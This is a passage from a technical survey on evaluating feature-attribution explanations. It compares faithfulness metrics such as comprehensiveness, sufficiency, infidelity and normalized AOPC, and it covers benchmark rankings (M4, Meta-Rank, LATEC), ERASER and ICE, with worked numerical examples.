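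Diagnosticity also depends on the setting. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports diagnosticity of only 39% for normalised comprehensiveness and 35% for normalised sufficiency. "Soft" versions, which use the attribution scores when removing words, reached 53% and 46%. The results varied more between tasks than between attribution methods.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends the idea to explanations that language models write in words, using edited models to obtain the pairs. If a model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because it has stored her occupation as singer, an explanation that cites her album sales is unfaithful. Existing metrics often did no better than chance.

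### When reliable metrics still disagree

Two perfectly reliable metrics can disagree because they measure different things, but all these tests count disagreement as a sign of poor measurement. Shanklin and colleagues define two metrics as rank-non-equivalent if there is some model, input and pair of explanations for which the metrics rank the two explanations in strictly opposite orders.

Their proof for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness uses a model of four features. All four features equal 1 and the output is 20. Removing them one at a time causes drops of 12, 3, 2 and 1. With only two features present, the output is:

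| Features kept | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |

Infidelity compares the scores with the four single drops. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the top two features. The best result on each metric is in bold.

| Attribution | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
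| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution ranks first on one metric. Feature 1 matters most when the other three features are present, so the attribution that gives it a score of 12 ranks first on infidelity. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, so the same attribution ranks last on sufficiency. The example shows that rankings can reverse between metrics even without measurement error, but not how often this happens.

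Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is underspecified. An explanation is faithful if what it claims about the model is accurate, but an attribution makes no definite claim. Someone could read it as a prediction of how much the output will change, as a ranking, or as a list of the features that matter, and each reading requires a different test. The researchers express eight existing metrics in a common form and find that the metrics differ in which altered inputs they compare, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. Further validation can't settle these choices, so evaluators have to justify them by how people will use the explanation.

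They try this out on notices of refused credit, using a procedure proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo. It compares the refused applicant with an approved reference applicant, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their risk scores among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. A reference applicant who only just qualified suits the purpose of the notice, which is to tell the refused applicant what separated them from approval.

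The purpose is less helpful for choosing a metric when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4 but have no effect separately, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives each interacting factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but fails in the earlier case of two debts, so here the purpose narrows the choice of metric without determining it.

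### How often the metrics agree

*DocXEval* compares 13 attribution methods on eight data sets of documents, such as forms and receipts. It ranks the methods by each metric and computes Spearman's correlation between the rankings.

AOPC, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation, a related correlation metric and the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves correlated strongly with each other. Sensitivity-n correlated moderately with the other faithfulness metrics, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and a yes-or-no version of monotonicity did not correlate with any of them. The yes-or-no test almost always returned "no", because a single small rise in an otherwise falling curve is enough to fail it. Infidelity scores were nearly identical for every method except the two based on attention. Among the complexity metrics, entropy, the Gini index and a count of features had correlations of 0.54 to 0.66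 with each other, while effective complexity was nearly unrelated to them.

This is much better agreement than Tomsett and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Tomsett and colleagues correlated one method's scores across individual images, while *DocXEval* compared rankings of methods after averaging over a data set, which removes much of the variation between inputs. Its 13 methods also include several simple gradient methods that did poorly on most metrics, and a clear gap between good and bad methods makes rankings easier to reproduce.

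The metrics that agreed also remove the same groups of features and insert the same replacement values, as do the perturbation-based attribution methods. The study's version of infidelity instead adds noise directly to the input. Part of the agreement may therefore reflect a shared bias, which could also have improved the scores of occlusion, the method that *DocXEval* ranks as the most faithful.

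### Attributions optimised for a metric

If a metric measures the quality of an explanation, it makes sense to search for the explanation with the best score. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) calls a metric solvable because such a search is possible. For some metrics, the best explanation is already known. One metric correlates each word's score with the drop in the model's output when that word is removed. Occlusion always gets a perfect score on this metric because it uses those drops as its scores.

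They searched for the ranking of words with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, each averaged over every possible number of words. Sentences in their data average 19 words, which gives about 10¹⁷ rankings, too many to try, so they used beam search, which builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps only the 100 best partial rankings at each step. The search took 4.4 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME.

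The table gives results for a film review classifier and for two tests with planted cues. One test added a sentence only to reviews with a positive label. The other swapped common words such as "a" and "the" to match the label. The last two columns show the share of cue words that each method found.

| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Words removed before the answer changes | Added sentence | Swapped words |
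|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 25.2% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 28.1% | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 36.1% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 40.6% | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.218 | 54.5% | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.006 | 72.3% | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Zhou and Shah expected that beam search might exploit quirks of the metric. This would be an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. They found little sign of such exploitation. Beam search also needed the fewest removals to change the answer, although it was not optimising for that, and it kept its lead when they added noise to the rankings.

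Møller and colleagues apply the same principle to images by training a network for a high insertion area. In each training step, they pick a random number k, keep the k highest-scored pixels and reward the network if the classifier's output stays close to the original. Averaged over all values of k, this reward is the area under the curve. Selecting the top k pixels has no useful gradient, so they add random noise to the scores and use a smooth approximation. The beam search had already done much the same for text, although they write that they know of no earlier work that optimised these curves directly. Their version is faster to use because the trained network produces an attribution in one pass, without a new search for each input.

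When a method optimises a metric directly, a top score shows only that the optimisation worked. The score is evidence of a good explanation only if the metric is a good definition of quality. Researchers who accept that definition should compute the optimal explanation, and if they find it unconvincing, they have a reason to reject the metric. Zhou and Shah point out that any attribution method can also be turned into a metric by scoring other explanations on their distance from its output. Gradient saliency would then get the best score on the metric built from it, whether or not its explanations are good.

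The optimum is still a useful reference point, since few metrics have a threshold for a good score. In the table, random attributions score 0.006 and beam search scores 0.720. LIME's score is 90% of the way from random to beam search, and the gradient's is 30%. Beam search finds only an approximate optimum, so the true maximum may be a little higher.

Planted cues are harder to optimise for because the evaluator has information that the attribution method lacks. Beam search found the most cue words when the cue was an added sentence, which fits its target metric, since that metric tests explanations by removing words. SHAP and LIME did better than beam search when the cues were swapped words. A search based on deletion can overlook a word even when replacing it would change the answer, because deleting "the" is not the same as changing it to "a".

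## Comparing methods and models on shared benchmarks

A benchmark for attributions runs several methods on the same models and inputs, scores the results with the same metrics and ranks the methods. The ranking is useful only if the comparison is fair and the result holds for models and data outside the benchmark.

Five benchmarks have both problems. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tests methods on both images and film reviews. Meta-Rank, by Duan and colleagues, merges many small comparisons on convolutional networks into one leaderboard. LATEC, from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, is the largest, with 7,560 combinations of method, metric, model and data set. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) examines how results change with image size and type. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*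 (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) adds medical images and CLIP.

| Benchmark | Methods | Models | Data | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 6 | 9 image networks, 5 language models | ImageNet, film reviews | 5 |
| Meta-Rank | 8 | 6 convolutional networks | Objects, food, places, satellite images | MoRF and LeRF |
| LATEC | 17 | 9 networks | 9 sets of images, 3D scans and 3D point clouds | 20 |
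| Gevaert and colleagues | 17 | 3 convolutional networks | 8 sets of images | 14 |
| Kowsar and colleagues | 11 | ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT), CLIP | ImageNet, 10 sets of medical images | 6 |

### Fitting the methods to the models

Some methods run only on certain architectures. Attention methods need a transformer, so in LATEC they run on one of the three networks for each data set, while most other methods run on all three. M4 leaves cells blank where a method doesn't suit a model. Because most attribution methods were made for convolutional networks, Meta-Rank excludes vision transformers, so its leaderboard doesn't show how methods rank on them.

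A method's rules can also differ between architectures. LATEC uses one set of LRP rules for convolutional networks and another for transformers, where the usual rules no longer keep the total relevance constant. LRP's rank differs between the two kinds of network, but this could be due to the network, the rules, or both.

Guided Backpropagation is a more extreme case, since it differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* reports identical ImageNet scores for the two methods on four of the six metrics, for both ViT and CLIP. This is probably because these transformers use a different activation function, so Guided Backpropagation just computes the plain gradient and the benchmark in effect ranks one method twice.

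Kowsar and colleagues found that different methods did best on ViT and CLIP, and they attributed this to training because both networks supposedly divide the image into patches 32 pixels wide. But the supplement lists a ViT with 16-pixel patches for ImageNet, so part of the difference on ImageNet may come from the architecture.

### Resolution, signs and settings

Grad-CAM scores the cells of a coarse grid, LIME usually scores patches of neighbouring pixels, and gradient methods score single pixels. Gevaert and colleagues found that on larger images the coarse methods did better on some metrics and the fine ones did better on others. They suggest that the two groups may need different tests. Li and colleagues left LIME out of their image comparison because it groups pixels into patches. In the LATEC benchmark, Grad-CAM ranks as one of the more complex methods, although its maps look tidy,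 because the complexity metrics treat each pixel separately and so a broad highlight counts as complex.

One remedy is to score every map on the same regions. Gevaert and colleagues did this with a variant of sensitivity-n, a metric that correlates the attributions of random sets of features with the drops in output when those sets are removed. They divided each image into segments, averaged the attribution within each segment and removed random sets of segments instead of pixels. This made the metric much less noisy on large images, because 100 random sets cover a modest number of segments far better than they cover 50,176 pixels.

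A benchmark that ranks features by signed attribution for one method and by absolute value for another can also give identical attributions very different results. Suppose the model is s = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, with four features all equal to 1 and a replacement value of 0. The correct attribution is (4, −3, 1, 0) and the starting score is 2. Ranking by signed value removes the features in the order 1, 3, 4, 2, and the drops from the starting score are 4, 5, 5 and 2, with a mean of 4. Ranking by absolute value removes them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and the drops are 4, 1, 2 and 2, with a mean of 2.25.

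Rescaling can also distort the comparison. Kowsar and colleagues rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. This keeps the ranking of the features but turns (4, −3, 1, 0) into (1, 0, 0.57, 0.43), so the unused fourth feature gets 0.43 and the second gets 0. Infidelity depends on the sizes of the scores, so after rescaling it no longer tests the original attribution. This may be partly why infidelity barely separated the methods, with values between 0.075 and 0.090 on ResNet-50. Kowsar and colleagues concluded that methods differ mainly in robustness, but the rescaling could have hidden differences in faithfulness.

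Gevaert and colleagues instead multiplied each attribution by the constant β that makes its infidelity as low as possible:

β = E[ (Σᵢ Iᵢaᵢ)(f(x) − f(x − I)) ] / E[ (Σᵢ Iᵢaᵢ)² ]

I is the random change to the input, as before. For the model s = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, the attribution (40, 20, 10, 0) had an infidelity of 425.25 only because of its scale. Here β is 0.1 and the infidelity falls to 0, as it should. But the attribution (−4, −2, −1, 0), which has every sign wrong, gets a β of −1 and also scores 0.

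Most methods have settings that affect both the quality of the explanation and the amount of computation. Computing the gradient takes one pass through the network. Kowsar and colleagues used 50 steps for Integrated Gradients, 25 noisy copies for SmoothGrad, and a sliding square for occlusion, which requires about 500 runs per image. For the combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, the paper lists 50 steps on each of 25 copies, or 1,250 gradients, while the supplement lists 25 steps on each of 5 copies, or 125. It is unclear which version produced the reported scores.

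The LATEC researchers tuned the methods' settings for each data set by looking at the attribution maps. This avoids tuning a method to the metrics, but it favours settings that produce plausible-looking maps. They checked the five best methods and found that reasonable changes to the settings had little effect on the results.

Extra computation does not always improve an attribution method's scores. Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, which builds on it and requires more computation, by counting the images on which each scored better. For most metrics, DeepSHAP scored better on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images. Its advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and DeepLIFT scored better on most MNIST images.

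### Turning scores into a leaderboard

M4 combines five metrics. Three are familiar: the MoRF drop, the gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves, and infidelity. A fourth measures how well an attribution locates a patch that Li and colleagues planted in the training images. The fifth, consensus, averages a method's maps for the same image across several networks and measures how similar each map is to the average. Consensus assumes that good networks use the same evidence. An edge detector would get a perfect score because its map doesn't depend on the network.

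The table shows the results for ResNet-50. Lower is better for infidelity and higher is better for the rest.

| Method | MoRF | LeRF–MoRF gap | Consensus | Infidelity | Planted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | – | 3.015 | 0.078 |

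Li and colleagues combined the metrics into one number per method. They standardised each metric by subtracting the mean of the methods' scores and dividing by the standard deviation, then added up the results, counting infidelity as negative and leaving out the random control. Grad-CAM came first with 1.2, followed by Integrated Gradients with −0.54 and SmoothGrad with −0.67.

The planted-patch test determined this ranking, although all three methods found the patch almost perfectly. Standardising the scores gives a spread of 0.002 on that test the same weight as a spread of 0.081 on MoRF. Without the planted-patch test, the rounded scores in the table add up to about 0.5 for SmoothGrad, 0 for Grad-CAM and −0.5 for Integrated Gradients, so SmoothGrad moves from last to first.

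Meta-Rank ignores the size of the differences and counts wins. Duan and colleagues ran their eight methods on 26 test cases, each a combination of a data set, a network and a removal order. If P is the share of cases in which method p beats method q, their leaderboard scores κ should satisfy:

κ_p − κ_q = log( P / (1 − P) )

A method that wins 13 of the 26 cases ties with the other method, and one that wins 20 leads by log(20/6), or 1.20. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so eight scores usually can't match all 28 differences exactly. The formula also has no finite value when one method wins every case.

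| Method | Meta-Rank score |
|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Gradient | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

Input×Gradient's lead over Integrated Gradients corresponds to winning about 56% of cases, or 15 of 26, which is too small a margin to show which method is better. The mix of cases also favors methods that suit satellite images, because ten of the 26 use the same set of satellite images and only four use photographs of places.

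Kowsar and colleagues ranked the methods on each of six metrics and averaged the ranks. Two of the metrics measure how fast the model's confidence and its accuracy recover as highlighted regions are restored to a blurred image. The supplement gives identical values for both in every row, so the averages count one result twice. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM ranks first on insertion and on both of these metrics, third on infidelity, tenth on sensitivity and last on deletion. Its average rank of 4.50 is the second best of the 11 methods. Counting the duplicated result once raises that average to 5.2 and puts Grad-CAM in a three-way tie for third. The main paper reports the same average as 2.67.

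Guided Backpropagation has the best average in that comparison, at 3.83. But none of the six metrics randomises the model's weights, so they could not detect the problem that made this method fail the MPRT on ordinary photographs.

An average rank also hides disagreement among metrics. In LATEC, Integrated Gradients and an attention method that uses LRP both have an average rank of 7.5 for faithfulness on images. The attention method ranks first on three of the 11 faithfulness metrics and 16th or 17th on three others, while Integrated Gradients mostly ranks near the middle. LATEC therefore also reports the standard deviation of the ranks, which is 6.0 for the attention method and 3.8 for Integrated Gradients.

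### Whether the rankings carry over

Duan and colleagues compared rankings of attribution methods from nine combinations of three networks and three data sets, and called a rank correlation above 0.8 strong. Two of the 18 correlations were strong when only the network changed, and five of 18 were strong when only the data set changed. For example, with the VGG-19 architecture, Guided Backpropagation did very well on ImageNet but was third from last on food photographs. None of the nine correlations between MoRF and LeRF rankings was strong.

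Duan and colleagues ranked the methods on a single ResNet-18 after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the training data, and the last three rankings were almost the same. This suggests that the differences in ranking between networks and data sets are more than measurement noise.

They also tested ROAD, which makes removed pixels harder to detect, on two of the combinations in both removal orders. None of the resulting correlations was strong, so ROAD was no better than plain removal. Four cases are too few to judge how ROAD performs in general, but they show that consistency between removal orders on one data set, the advantage originally claimed for ROAD, does not guarantee consistency elsewhere.

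LATEC found nearly the opposite, that rankings usually carry over between data sets and architectures, except for LRP and the methods related to Grad-CAM. The two benchmarks may disagree because they compare different methods and use different metrics. LATEC combines many metrics and includes LIME and KernelSHAP, which did badly on nearly every faithfulness metric for images. Including methods that do so badly makes rankings look stable. Meta-Rank uses one kind of metric and eight methods that all work backward through the network, so small changes can reorder them.

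LATEC's rankings changed with the type of data. LATEC recommends Expected Gradients, also known as GradientSHAP, as a first choice, reporting that it was consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. This is true for images, where its average ranks out of 17 methods were 5.9 for faithfulness and 4.2 for robustness. But on point clouds its average ranks were 8.0 and 7.5 out of 14, no better than the 7.5 expected from a random ranking.

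No single method was best throughout the other benchmarks either. In M4, Integrated Gradients did well on ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 but not on ResNet-50. Across all the data sets that Kowsar and colleagues used, SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT and occlusion on CLIP. SmoothGrad was near the bottom on ViT.

Gevaert and colleagues conclude that users should run a small benchmark on their own model and data. They suggest starting with a control, such as a random attribution or an edge detector, and using a pilot study to choose metrics that are reliable and don't duplicate each other. Users then discard methods that fail the model parameter randomization test (MPRT), score the rest, keep those that clearly beat the control, and compare the best ones in pairs. The researchers needed only 256 correctly classified images per data set for their own study.

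### Comparing one model's explanations with another's

To test whether a new architecture or training method makes a model easier to explain, some researchers compute attributions for two models and compare the faithfulness scores. But even perfect attributions may score differently on the two models.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two linear models:

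f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

With every feature equal to 1, both models output 1. Removing the features of f₁ one at a time, from most to least important, gives cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Their mean, which is AOPC as Edin and colleagues define it, is 0.75. The same procedure on f₂ gives 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.90. Both attributions are exactly right, but f₂ scores higher because it relies mostly on one feature.

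Interactions between features make the problem worse. Suppose a model outputs 0.7 if x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 0.3 if x₃ or x₄ is present. Its AOPC ranges from 0.325 to 0.6, depending on the order of removal. If the model instead requires both features in each pair, the range is 0.65 to 0.925. The worst ranking for the second model therefore scores higher than the best ranking for the first.

Edin and colleagues' solution, normalized AOPC, measures where a score falls within the range that is possible for that model and input:

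normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose an attribution method mistakenly swaps the two most important features in each linear model.

| | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible AOPC | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Highest possible AOPC | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| AOPC with the top two features swapped | 0.725 | 0.775 |
| Normalized AOPC with the top two features swapped | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The raw scores suggest that the method explains f₂ better. Normalizing reverses this result, which makes sense because confusing weights of 0.4 and 0.3 is a smaller mistake than confusing weights of 0.7 and 0.2.

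Finding the exact limits means trying every order of removal. Twelve words have 479 million orders, so for longer texts Edin and colleagues use beam search, as Zhou and Shah did, and double the number of partial orders it keeps until the limits stop changing. Keeping five was enough for most of their data sets, but one set of news articles needed 1,000. If the search misses the true limits, a good attribution can score above 1.

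Edin and colleagues applied the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) to 12 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. On the same data, the highest possible AOPC averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Normalizing the scores changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. Edin and colleagues found 11 studies at leading conferences that had compared raw scores across models, and they argue that those studies' conclusions may be wrong.

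Normalizing AOPC gives every model the same best and worst scores, but the average score of a random ranking still varies between models. It is one third in the model that needs one feature from each pair and two thirds in the model that needs both. Comparisons between models therefore still need a random control for each model. The token that replaces removed features may also differ between models. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-text token instead.

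In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), Hesse and colleagues, who created FunnyBirds, propose a different approach, the in-domain single-deletion score. As in FunnyBirds, it compares attributions with the drops in output from removing one part at a time, using a network trained on images with missing parts. The score depends on the order of the drops, not their size, so a correct attribution gets the maximum score for both f₁ and f₂. Single deletion still fails when features can replace each other, but normalized AOPC can distinguish good rankings from bad ones in that case because it also removes features together.

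Hesse and colleagues used their score to rank 23 attribution methods. Models designed to be explainable did much better than standard ones, and Integrated Gradients could beat both Grad-CAM-style methods and methods that alter the input. Keeping the signs of the attributions mattered more than researchers had assumed. Some design choices improved the attributions of many methods, but there was a trade-off between a network's attribution score and its accuracy.

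### Shared software and reporting standards

Shared code removes one source of inconsistency. The Quantus library implements metrics from six families, so two teams that report max-sensitivity can use the same formula. Sarpong and Commey recommend it as a reference implementation. But evaluators still have to choose the replacement value, the number of samples and how to rescale the maps.

The library's 2023 release mainly supported classifiers of images, time series and tables, with text support still planned. New kinds of data take extra work. The LATEC researchers, for example, had to adapt existing image metrics to 3D scans and point clouds. For a language model, evaluators must decide for themselves what counts as a feature, how to remove it and which part of the response to score, because a general library can't settle these questions.

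Two proposals from 2026 would make such choices visible. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a standard form for anyone who introduces a metric. After reviewing 11 surveys, Gipiškis and Kurasova concluded that papers often omit what property a metric measures, where it is valid or whether code is available. The card covers all of these, along with the metric's assumptions, known failures and conflicts with other metrics. It also includes how a method could get a good score without giving a better explanation.

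Their sample card for the deletion metric warns that a method could exploit the metric by choosing pixels whose removal produces strange images. But it calls the result a "high" score, although a lower area under the deletion curve is better. Adding a field to the form for which direction is better would prevent this kind of mistake.

Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions includes the exact output explained, the size of the features, the treatment of signs, the baseline, the number of samples and the random seeds. A study should also report a randomisation test, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the failures most likely in its setting. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey advise checking that both explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their baselines and approximation errors, before reporting a real disagreement.

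A completed checklist would have exposed the conflicting patch sizes and sample counts in Kowsar and colleagues' benchmark. But the checklist covers the attribution method more fully than the metric. One of its worked examples reports an insertion score of 0.74 without specifying the starting image. Neither proposal covers how a benchmark combined its metrics into a ranking, so M4's planted patch and the duplicate metric could still have determined the order without anyone noticing.

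## Scoring word attributions in text classification

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens cannot be greyed out like part of a photograph, so to remove one, an evaluator has to delete it or replace it with a special mask token or other text.

Deleting a word moves every later token to a new position and often breaks the grammar. It can also create evidence, since deleting "not" from "the film is not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), many implementations replace tokens instead, to keep the input length or tokenization stable.

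When a word spans several tokens, its score depends on how the token scores are combined. Suppose a classifier splits "unwatchable" into three tokens with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and keeps "dull" as one token with a score of 0.4. Adding the token scores gives "unwatchable" 0.6 and ranks it above "dull", but averaging them gives it 0.2 and ranks it below.

### ERASER: deletion scores and human evidence

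The ERASER benchmark introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency alongside scores for how well attributions agree with human annotations. DeYoung and colleagues gathered seven data sets in which annotators had marked the words or sentences that support the right answer. The average text length ranges from 16 tokens in e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other, to 4,761 tokens in Evidence Inference, which contains reports of clinical trials. Annotators often mark just enough evidence to justify an answer, so DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller markings for parts of three data sets.

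If an attribution yields a list of words, ERASER measures how much the list overlaps with the words that annotators marked. Suppose an annotator marks four words, and the attribution selects three of them plus one other. Precision and recall are both 0.75, so their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is also 0.75. The overlap divided by the union is 0.6, and ERASER counts any ratio above 0.5 as a match. If the attribution ranks all the words, ERASER uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher when marked words rank near the top. A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the fraction of words that the annotators marked.

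| Data set | Ranking | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| e-SNLI | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |
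| Evidence Inference | Attention | 0.506 | −0.002 | −0.023 |
| Evidence Inference | LIME | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.128 |
| Evidence Inference | Random | 0.014 | −0.001 | −0.026 |

Attention agreed best with human annotations on five of the seven data sets, while LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. The two measures diverged most on the clinical trials, where attention found the passages that doctors had marked far better than chance, yet deleting its top words affected the output no more than deleting random ones. That classifier performed poorly, so it may have located the evidence without using it much. LIME's lead on comprehensiveness should also be discounted somewhat, because LIME usually computes its scores by deleting words, as the metric does.

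### Unfamiliar text and five ways to remove a word

Hooker and colleagues had objected that the drop in a removal test may come from unfamiliar input rather than missing information. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that this objection is too weak. They think the cause of the drop is clear for a single trained model, because replacing the words changed the output. Their concern is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the model's response to unfamiliar text may reflect something else.

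One example is a BERT classifier trained to judge single words as positive or negative. Replacing the only word with a mask token always produces the same input, so every explanation compares the word's score with the same fixed number. The training data contained no mask tokens, so that number depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings. If the classifier gives "superb" a score of 0.95 and the mask token 0.50, the word's importance is 0.45. If another random start had given the mask token 0.90, the importance would be 0.05, even though both models give "superb" the same score.

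To find the least disruptive replacement, Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the loss of accuracy. They tested BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on two data sets with five kinds of removal:

- Covering tokens with the mask token, or blocking the model's attention to them, did least harm.
- Deleting tokens cost up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention for RoBERTa on short film reviews.
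- Setting a token's internal numbers to zero cost up to 10.5 points more than the mask token for BERT on the same reviews.
- Averaging the output over likely words that a language model filled in was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option.

They interpret lower accuracy as a sign that the input is less familiar to the model. This is doubtful for the filled-in words, which should look more natural than a row of masks and may have lowered accuracy by adding misleading evidence.

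Changing the training helped more than choosing a better replacement. In counterfactual training, each batch contains every text twice, once intact and once with only 5% to 50% of its tokens left. This improved accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between the replacements. Accuracy on intact text fell by 0.7 points on average across six data sets.

The explanation scores usually got worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points. Hase and colleagues suggest that text a model has never learned to handle can more easily push its confidence to 0 or 1. They warn against preferring the ordinary model just because its explanations score better.

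A crude search that sampled random sets of words and kept the set with the best score beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Both methods had the same computing budget, usually 1,000 runs of the model. An attribution can therefore score much better than one random set of words and still score worse than the best of many random sets.

### ICE: comparison with random sets of words

DeYoung and colleagues published scores for random rankings, but a reader still has to judge whether the gap between a method and the random ranking means anything. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, make the comparison part of the metric and repeat it with two ways of removing tokens. ICE stands for Intervention-Consistent Explanation. For each text, the procedure is:

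1. Keep the top 20% of tokens and delete or replace the rest.
2. Compute how much of the model's original score survives.
3. Do the same for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens.
4. Report the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the attribution beats.

The surviving share is called normalised score retention (NSR):

NSR = (s_kept − s_empty) / (s_full − s_empty)

Here s_full is the score for the whole text, s_kept is the score for the selected tokens alone, and s_empty is the score for a prompt with the instructions but no text. NSR rescales sufficiency so that 1 means the selected tokens preserve the whole score and 0 means they do no better than an empty text. Values can fall outside this range.

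The first way to remove the tokens that an attribution did not select is to delete them. The second, infill, keeps the text at its original length by replacing them with random tokens from other texts in the data set, excluding listed words that would give away a label. Basu and Chakraborty illustrate both with the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", in which the attribution selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". The model gives the full phrase a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text a score of 0.50.

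| | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| NSR | 0.22/0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11/0.28 = 0.39 |
| Random sets beaten | 46 of 50 (92%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

Basu and Chakraborty call a win rate above 60% faithful, 55% to 60% weakly faithful, 50% to 55% near random, and anything lower anti-faithful. They label the infill result of 68% weakly faithful, although it is faithful on their own scale. The example is also too short for a good test. Five words make only ten possible pairs, including the attribution's own, and ties do not count as wins, so even a perfect choice would win only about 90% of the time. A 20-word sentence has 4,845 possible sets of four words, which makes this effect negligible.

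ICE was applied to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 texts from each of four English data sets. The attributions were gradients and attention weights averaged over the whole network. The table gives some of the win rates for attention.

| Model and data | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
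| Llama 3.1, long film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek, short film reviews | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, whether attention or gradients scores higher depends on the removal method. Gradients scored about 83% under both deletion and infill, while attention scored slightly higher than that under deletion and far lower under infill. One possible reason is that the task depends on how two sentences relate, and infilling with random words from other examples may create a new relation between them.

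This 44-point gap is exceptional. The two win rates for attention were within 10 points of each other in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and data set, and the switch moved the result across the 55% line in only five. Infill tended to give lower win rates on short texts, but it gave higher ones on long reviews for four of the seven models, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very little that resembles a review.

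Basu and Chakraborty checked whether infill added words that hinted at a label. It did in 3.7% of 490 examples, and the win rate on those examples differed from the rest by three points, which was not statistically significant. Their list of excluded words did not cover the topic words in AG News, a set of news articles sorted by subject.

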